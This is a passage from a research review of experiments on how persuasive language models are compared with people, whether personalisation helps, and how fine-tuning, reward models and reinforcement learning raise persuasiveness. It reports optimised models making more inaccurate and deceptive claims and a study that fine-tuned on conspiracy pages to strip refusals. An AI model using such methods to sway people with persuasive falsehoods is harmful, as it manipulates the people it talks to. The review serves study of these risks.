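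Such differences are to be expected, because the studies measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement with the claims in propaganda, and Karinshak and colleagues measured how persuasive vaccination messages seemed to readers. Another study counted how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some held conversations while others wrote a single text. An average across these studies doesn't describe any particular model or situation.

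Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic or the format explained why results varied between studies. None had a significant effect on its own. An equation combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation, and in it models did better relative to people in conversation than with single messages, by a *g* of 0.49.

However, this equation estimates six numbers from only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 when topic and format are the same, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may have overfitted the data, so the equation may match accidents in these 12 results rather than a real pattern. Their explanation that format matters is plausible, and *Levers* supports it, but these seven studies can't establish it.

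### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

A better way to compare models with people is to keep the task the same and change only the persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this in four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 participants.

In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader and rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using the facts prompt from *Levers*.

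The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader and gave the more skilled ones good reasons to try hard:

- The random laypeople were 132 online workers, who could earn a £10 bonus for good results.
- The selected laypeople were 87 of the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.
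- The professional canvassers were 19 people from a British firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

The best persuader in each of the last three groups won £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI.

| Persuader | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
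|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the random laypeople did, so skill and preparation clearly helped. But the AI moved people further than every human group did, and it led on all ten positions. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

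The team looked for individuals who were more persuasive than the AI and found none. The best individual's estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same analysis. Estimates for individuals are uncertain, so a few may be better than they appear, but there can't be many who match the AI at this task.

The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. Participants could not paste in text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so the persuaders had to write every answer from scratch. Canvassers usually work face to face, where a friendly manner may matter more. People who know their audience, such as friends or doctors, might also do better than any of these groups.

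People's beliefs about the AI could also reduce its lead. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning participants beforehand that ChatGPT was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters had never learned how well they were doing, so Hackenburg and colleagues invited them back for coaching, and 43 came. Over eight hours, they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also choose any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

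After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point to 9.7 points, the highest for any human group. The interval for that gain ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

In the second test, the researchers had some of the AI models write replies of about 55 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. This roughly matched the debaters, who had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, which erased its lead over the coached debaters. The remaining difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

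The AI's advantage over the coached debaters therefore depends on how much it writes, how quickly it writes, or both. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. It does help with a question that *Levers* left open. The slowed AI could still answer each person's objections, and its conversations had about as many turns, so responding to the person is evidently not enough to put the AI ahead of a skilled human.

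Hackenburg and colleagues believe that persuasion depends on the number of claims. The slowed AI made about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only about half as much. Across 13 human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

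The debaters' own figures fit this less well. An increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies they made only four or five claims per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. So either extra claims soon stop helping or the debaters made up for having fewer in some other way. When the analysis includes the slowed AI, people are 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that makes the same number of claims, although this just misses statistical significance (−0.1 to 3.0).

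Accuracy seems to have mattered little to listeners. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

### Real donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Its human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude was prompted to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

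Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more.

This is stronger evidence than an attitude scale because the money was real. But the sum was small and people had only just received it, so it was easier to give away than a monthly payment from their own account. The canvassers again had to work by text, without their usual face-to-face contact.

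In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again. For the political positions, 2,782 people answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and 1.5 points below the AI's.

About a seventh of the AI's effect had therefore lasted, compared with more than a third after one month in *Levers*. The models and topics were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of a conversation's effect fades within a year. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. This time, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

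## Fitting the message to the person, 2023 to 2026

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from about 50 million voters to target political advertisements. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) think the firm most likely exaggerated its success. Language models have revived concern about such targeting because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

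### Three things called targeting

People use "targeting" for three activities that need different data and could help for different reasons.

A campaign can save money by not sending a message to people who would never respond, even if the message is no more persuasive to those who do receive it. To do this, the campaign needs to predict who is open to persuasion. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation that combined polls with municipal data to find out where parties' supporters and potential supporters lived. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) found in a computer simulation that campaigns could gain by concentrating on voters who already liked the candidate.

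A campaign can also choose which ready-made message each person gets. This helps only if different messages work best on different people. The campaign also needs to know people's traits and to have tested which messages work on which groups. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that political messages usually sway different groups in similar ways. But they also describe a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, which found that targeting by demographic and political traits had a significant advantage on some issues.

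Finally, a campaign can have a language model write a new message for each person, based on traits such as age and party or on reasons the person has given. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, a message that fits people's traits can seem more relevant and lead them to relate it to themselves. If the model knows someone's reasons, it can also answer their actual objection. This kind of targeting requires data on each person, but no stock of tested messages. Most experiments with language models test it.

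### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts, and 120 people said which of each pair they found more effective. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion preferred the extraverts' advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.63). The figures were 0.36 (0.16 to 0.56) for openness to new experience and 0.29 (0.05 to 0.53) for conscientiousness. Agreeableness had no significant effect.

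When the team repeated the experiment with 471 people, the three effects fell to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20, so the small first study had probably overestimated them. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference.

These results show that extraverts and introverts like different advertisements, but only the last experiment tested whether a personalised advertisement works better than a generic one. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people, each based on the person's most unusual trait. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the personalised version 0.43 points higher than a generic one on a 7-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.31 (0.08 to 0.53). They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, an effect of 0.24 (0.01 to 0.47). For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant. The personalised Rome advertisements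 printed in the paper are longer than the generic one, so length may explain part of the benefit.

Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects, of which 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. However, these were effects on ratings and on what people said they would pay. In one experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. Matching the message to the person raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations for the advertisement and 0.23 for the speech, but had no significant effect on what people would pay or donate.

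Simchon and colleagues tested political advertisements in four studies, one with 440 British participants and the others with about 800 each. The first two studies tested choosing among existing messages, using ten real Facebook advertisements. A language model scored how well each advertisement would appeal to people high in openness, and participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The other two studies used advertisements that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. The table shows how much ratings changed for each additional standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement's score and the person's.

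| Advertisements | Change in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real, first study | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real, second study | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.0003 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The effects were smaller when a model adapted the wording. The real advertisements probably differed in subject as well as style, so people may have preferred the ones that matched their politics.

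Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when advertisements reach many people. In their simulation, a typical improvement in matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. They count anyone who rates an advertisement above the midpoint as persuaded, but they cite a correlation of only 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three follow-up studies in which people saw pop-up warnings about targeting. Targeted messages still had a persuasive advantage.

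### Debating an opponent who knows your age and party

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured changes of opinion directly. In 600 ten-minute online debates, 900 Americans argued against either GPT-4 or another participant. The software assigned each person a topic and a side at random. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

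The table compares the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The baseline is a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The last figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data, but other researchers have misread it as the benefit of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that personalisation has a "decisive role".

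Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personalisation. The paper gives only a p-value for this comparison, 0.04. Dividing the odds (1.812 / 1.219) gives an increase of about 49%, and the p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly 2% to nearly 120%, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

Participants in these debates also argued a side themselves. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data, they tended to move towards their assigned side, as Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters had. So GPT-4 with personal data may have overcome some of this self-persuasion. It is unclear how, because its style hardly differed from that of GPT-4 without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect it raised different issues.

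### Experiments that found little or no benefit

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test with single messages. In July 2023, they had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four policy issues for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on one to nine of their own traits, such as age, religion, occupation and party. A third group read a message based on false traits, and a control group read nothing.

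The generic messages moved people 6.20 points relative to the control group, the correctly targeted ones 4.83 and the falsely targeted ones 3.12. The correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly from either of the others. The p-value for their comparison with the generic messages (0.226) implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points less persuasive to 0.9 points more, so targeting may still have a small benefit. Each extra trait added 0.13 points, also not a significant effect.

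Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone, GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or it may reduce a varied group to a stereotype that puts readers off.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested another way of fitting the message to the reader, in an experiment with 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. Compared with ordinary GPT-4 messages, this made arguments for a position 1.23 points more persuasive and arguments against it 1.28 points less persuasive, but neither difference was significant. Participants correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too weak to help.

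Argyle and colleagues tested both customisation and what psychologists call elaboration, the amount of thought a person gives to an argument. An influential theory, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that people who think harder about a good argument change their minds more, and for longer. In May 2024, the team ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting view in one of four ways:

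- a generic message
- a message based on the person's demographic and political details
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it gave no new arguments but drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

The first three approaches had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, although Argyle and colleagues had expected each approach to be more persuasive than the one before it. The interview had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration. The approaches that worked moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. People who moved closer to their opponents' position generally did not come to respect those opponents more.

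The poor result for the interview also counts against the idea that a chatbot can get people to persuade themselves. People in the essay and debate experiments had to argue an assigned side, but someone being interviewed can keep defending their own view.

Argyle and colleagues report that their experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches. If so, sample size alone cannot explain why they did not find the three-point advantage that *Levers* found for conversation. Their conversations were short, which may be part of the reason. The models in both kinds of conversation also received personal details, so neither kind tested elaboration alone.

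In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. In the first experiment, the model's prompt included the person's initial attitude and their written reason for it. Later, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI. They also trained a reward model that could use the same information to choose the most persuasive reply. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

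### How small 0.43 points is

The average conversation in *Levers* shifted opinion by 9.4 points, and personalisation added less than 5% of that. Personalising 22 conversations would add about as much total opinion change as holding one more conversation.

An effect this small is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

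*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / difference²*

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If *s* is 25 points and the researchers ask for opinions only afterwards, a difference of 0.43 requires 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 0.185, or about 53,000 people per group. Asking beforehand as well, with the same correlation of 0.9 as in the earlier examples, reduces this to about 10,000.

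| Effect to detect | People per group, asked only afterwards | People per group, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation, 9.4 points | about 110 | about 20 |
| Personalisation, 0.43 points | about 53,000 | about 10,000 |

Hackenburg and Margetts asked people for their views only after they had read the message, with about 1,400 people in the generic group and 5,500 in the correctly targeted one. Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people per group in each experiment. Both studies could easily have missed a gain the size of the one in *Levers*, so their results do not contradict that finding.

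### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared and measured.

| Study | Data about the person | Main comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, motivation, moral or political outlook | Mostly messages for a different type of person | Ratings, stated willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Advertisements that fit less well | Ratings |
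| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | A human without the data | Change in agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Generic message | Agreement |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political details | Generic message | Change in attitude |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial attitude and reasons, later with nine more details | Same approach without the data | Change in attitude |

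Targeting can appear to help because of what it is compared with. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that the generic message moved people 8.37 points, correctly targeted messages 5.62 and falsely targeted ones only 0.96. A study that compared only the two targeted groups would have reported a large benefit from targeting. Messages written for the wrong person may put readers off, which makes any message that avoids this look good.

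The effect also depends on which outcome is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's personality or emotional language affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect what they decided to give.

Teeny and Matz instead blamed the limited personal data, arguing that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no benefit from simple demographic facts and that rich psychological traits work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain them. Both sides agreed that GPT-4 might not have personalised the messages enough.

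The evidence so far gives only limited support to the idea that personalization adds little because models know too little about each person. Salvi and colleagues found a benefit with just six basic facts, while the models in *Levers* gained less than half a point from knowing people's own reasons. But a paragraph of reasons is far less than a chatbot could learn from months of conversation.

A conversation may also make personal data less useful, because people reveal their views as they talk. Even a *Levers* model that started with no data could respond to what people said. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had less chance to learn about the person, which may have made the six facts more valuable. But if this explanation is right, personal data should help most with single messages, where the model otherwise knows nothing about the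 reader, and neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found a clear benefit there.

*Levers* provides the best estimate for political attitudes, because it used a fair comparison and by far the largest sample. That estimate may not apply to other subjects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that people also ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects, where they have less basis for deciding whether to trust the answer.

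### Chatbots that remember

Developers are designing persuasive systems with longer memories. *MERIT* (2026), for example, describes an insurance sales agent that records how earlier conversations went and which strategies worked on each simulated customer.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested chatbot memory with real people, though not for political persuasion. In the study, 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a third had no personal information.

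Repeated use affected people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. But personalisation affected some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. So memory might increase a chatbot's influence by changing what people tell or ask it, even without making any single argument more convincing.

Even if the study had measured political attitudes, it would have been too small to settle whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of *d* = 0.30. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of that size is 7.5 points, about 17 times the gain from personalisation in *Levers*.

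## Training a model to persuade, from the 2021 forecast to 2026

In *Levers*, giving a model personal data about the listener added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Training a model on what has already changed people's minds could add more. One researcher explained why in 2021, before most of the experiments with GPT-3.

### Why persuasion looked easy to train

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that persuasion suits machine learning because feedback is quick and plentiful. A developer can let someone talk to a model for ten minutes, then ask what they think and use the answer to score the model. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million such conversations.

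Explanations are harder to score than persuasion, because someone who knows the subject has to check that they are correct. Barnes therefore thought it would be easier to train models to be convincing than to be right. A company could train a persuasive model unintentionally. If it trained its assistant on customers' reactions, the assistant would tend to tell people what they want to hear.

She also gave reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there are probably few easy tricks left to find. Searches for extreme methods of influence, such as the American MKUltra programme, had little success. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The quick feedback is also flawed, because the opinion someone gives straight after a conversation may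 not last or may not be what they really believe.

Barnes estimated the chances that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce certain systems at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15% to an AI that about half of people would trust above all other sources after talking to it. She gave 30% to a companion that influences its user as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and 30% to an assistant that its user trusts to filter the news. She called these numbers "very made-up".

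She thought the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as that from the usual alignment failures, in which a capable AI pursues goals its developers never intended. But the two overlap, and she suggested that about a quarter of catastrophic alignment failure scenarios might involve society-wide persuasion.

### What fine-tuning and a reward model added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2025. They trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. At Barnes's rate, these would have cost about $190,000, a tiny fraction of the budget she had imagined.

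They fine-tuned two open models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 405 billion, on highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

The reward model was a separate, fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. It selected among the chatbot's draft replies without changing the chatbot's weights, so this was not reinforcement learning.

The second experiment tested each open model with neither method, one method, and both. All versions had a prompt telling them to persuade, so the comparison shows what training adds to prompting. The team also used the reward model with commercial models.

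| Models | Method | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two open models | Fine-tuning | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Two open models | Reward model, 12 drafts | 2.32 |
| Commercial models, second experiment | Reward model, 12 drafts | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Commercial models, third experiment | Reward model, 20 drafts | 0.80 |

Combining the two methods brought no significant extra benefit. Across both experiments, the reward model added an average of 0.63 points to commercial models.

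With the reward model, the smaller open model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly above that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model that chose the small model's replies was a copy of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's own service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI entirely would need a different reward model, and the experiment doesn't show how well a small one would work.

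Fine-tuning may have failed because a model that imitates successful conversations learns both from those with good arguments and from those where the listener was easy to persuade. The reward model learned to predict how far opinions would move, so it could compare more successful conversations with less successful ones.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The gain from choosing among drafts depends on how much the drafts differ, how well the reward model can tell them apart, and how many there are. If the true effects and the predicted scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain over a random draft is

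*gain = s × r × m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, *r* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and *m* is the expected highest value among *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 12 draws *m* is about 1.63, for 20 it is 1.87, and for 100 it is 2.51.

If the predictor is perfect, *r* is 1 and the chosen draft is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical one. An imperfect predictor reduces this average gain to *r* times 1.63 standard deviations, because part of the chosen draft's high score is error.

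The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the true effects of the drafts at one turn have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Correlation of predicted and true effects | Gain with 12 drafts | Gain with 20 drafts | Gain with 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

A weak predictor limits the gain, even with many drafts. With a correlation of 0.2, the software would need more than 20,000 drafts to match what a correlation of 0.5 achieves with 12. Generating very many drafts also adds a risk that the formula leaves out. If the reward model badly overrates some unusual kind of reply, a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one.

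The first row fits the result for the open models, because a gain of 0.33 points per turn comes to 2.3 points over seven turns if the gains add. Other combinations of spread and correlation would fit just as well, but their product must be small. So either the reward model was poor at picking the more persuasive draft or the drafts differed little in persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts are more alike, which means a smaller *s* in the formula. The gain appeared only in the third experiment, but the increase from 12 to 20 drafts can't explain this, since it raises *m* by just 15%. The models also differed between the two experiments, which may matter more.

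The team generated all the drafts at each turn from the same prompt. Drafts from several prompts would probably have varied more, so using the reward model to choose among them might have increased persuasion more.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims in their conversations by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. So training on persuasive conversations does not always make a model less accurate.

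The facts prompt reduced the accuracy of the most persuasive models by far more than that, and OpenAI's own training seems to have caused a larger drop too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Outsiders can't tell which part of OpenAI's training caused either change, or whether the same part caused both.

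Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. Each prediction used data that excluded that conversation, so that lucky results wouldn't inflate the estimate.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
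| Effect on everyone (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on initial opponents (points) | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of claims.

The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the 0.30 points per claim that the team found when comparing prompts, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the reward model added. Unless those claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have picked better replies in some other way.

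El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they optimised models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models were told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so even the largest may start from a low level.

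### Successive stages of training

A study from October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compares kinds of training on human readers. The researchers started with an open model with 8 billion weights and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, because it otherwise still refused some requests to write persuasively.
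2. They fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion experiment.
3. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Here, each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and the better one had moved its reader further.

They randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Each person read texts on ten divisive issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after reading each one. One group read neutral texts. The other four read texts tailored to their personal details by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages.

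| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning added 0.076 points (*d* = 0.30). If the agreement scale ran from 1 to 5, like the study's scale for political orientation, that is about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The *d* looks larger because the researchers divided the gain by the spread of people's average changes over ten issues, which is much narrower than the spread of opinions.

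According to the table, preference optimisation added nothing measurable, and GPT-4 did no better than neutral texts. But the paper's supplementary analysis contradicts both results. For readers whose initial agreement was middling, it puts GPT-4 0.127 points above the neutral texts, and the preference-optimised model 0.121 points below the fine-tuned one. These figures would nearly match the table if one of the two analyses had swapped the labels for GPT-4 and the preference-optimised model.

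If the error is in the table, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the fine-tuned model, and preference optimisation undid the benefit of fine-tuning. That is plausible, since GPT-4's messages had moved people by several points in earlier experiments. It is safer to conclude that persuasive fine-tuning helped, because the estimated benefit is about 0.075 points in both analyses.

This benefit doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of fine-tuning in *Levers*. Fine-tuning in *Levers* had to improve on a model that could already follow an instruction to persuade, while in this study it had to improve on one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, which may have made that model worse at arguing. The training instructions also changed, from giving an opinion in the first stage to making a text more persuasive in the second. If the researchers kept those instructions when they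 generated the texts, part of the benefit may come from the prompt. They did not preregister the study, and they measured opinions only immediately after participants read the texts.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the model's attempts to persuade, and paying a person to listen to every attempt is expensive. Some researchers therefore use another language model as the listener.

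*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its framework on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal, even if the listener knows how they choose. In an invented example, 30% of used cars are good, and a buyer buys only if a car is at least 50% likely to be good. With no further information, the buyer never buys. If the seller commits to recommending every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, 60% of all cars get a recommendation, half of those are good, and the buyer buys every recommended car.

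In the experiments, a model with 3 billion weights argued for a claim, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights played the listener. The listener chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Reinforcement learning adjusted only the persuader's weights, rewarding it for how far the listener moved toward "strongly support" from its starting position. Cheng and You then tested the persuader on this listener and on two others not used in training. The table shows how far each listener moved, on a scale from 1 to 7, after three rounds of argument.

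| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped with all three listeners, so the persuader had not just learned what works on one of them. But the gain on the Llama listener was only 0.17, or about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the same listener by 1.27. The choice of listener also mattered more than the training. Before training, the small persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A persuader's score against a simulated listener is therefore weak evidence of how far it would move a person.

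Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read conversations and judge whether the simulated listener had reacted sensibly, but did not measure whether the trained persuader changed any of these people's minds.

Human raters had a similar role in *PersuaRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach an insurance sales system which combination of specialised models should produce each reply. Raters scored the replies for qualities such as fluency and persuasive effectiveness. Those scores measure how persuasive a reply seems to a rater, not whether a customer would buy insurance.

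*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives evidence that models and people react differently to arguments. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. They then asked eight language models to play the original poster.

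The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge could reach 1, since whether a particular person changes their mind is partly chance, but the models also made systematic errors. They judged replies that introduced new content to be less persuasive, though people found them more persuasive. Confident wording helped persuade people but didn't affect the models' judgments, and the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

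A persuader trained on such listeners might learn to repeat the listener's own terms and avoid new arguments, which would probably make it less persuasive to people. Some of what it learns should still be useful, since both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links.

The eight models also agreed with one another much more than with people. This weakens the evidence from Cheng and You's other two listeners, because a trick that works on one model may work on another but fail on people.

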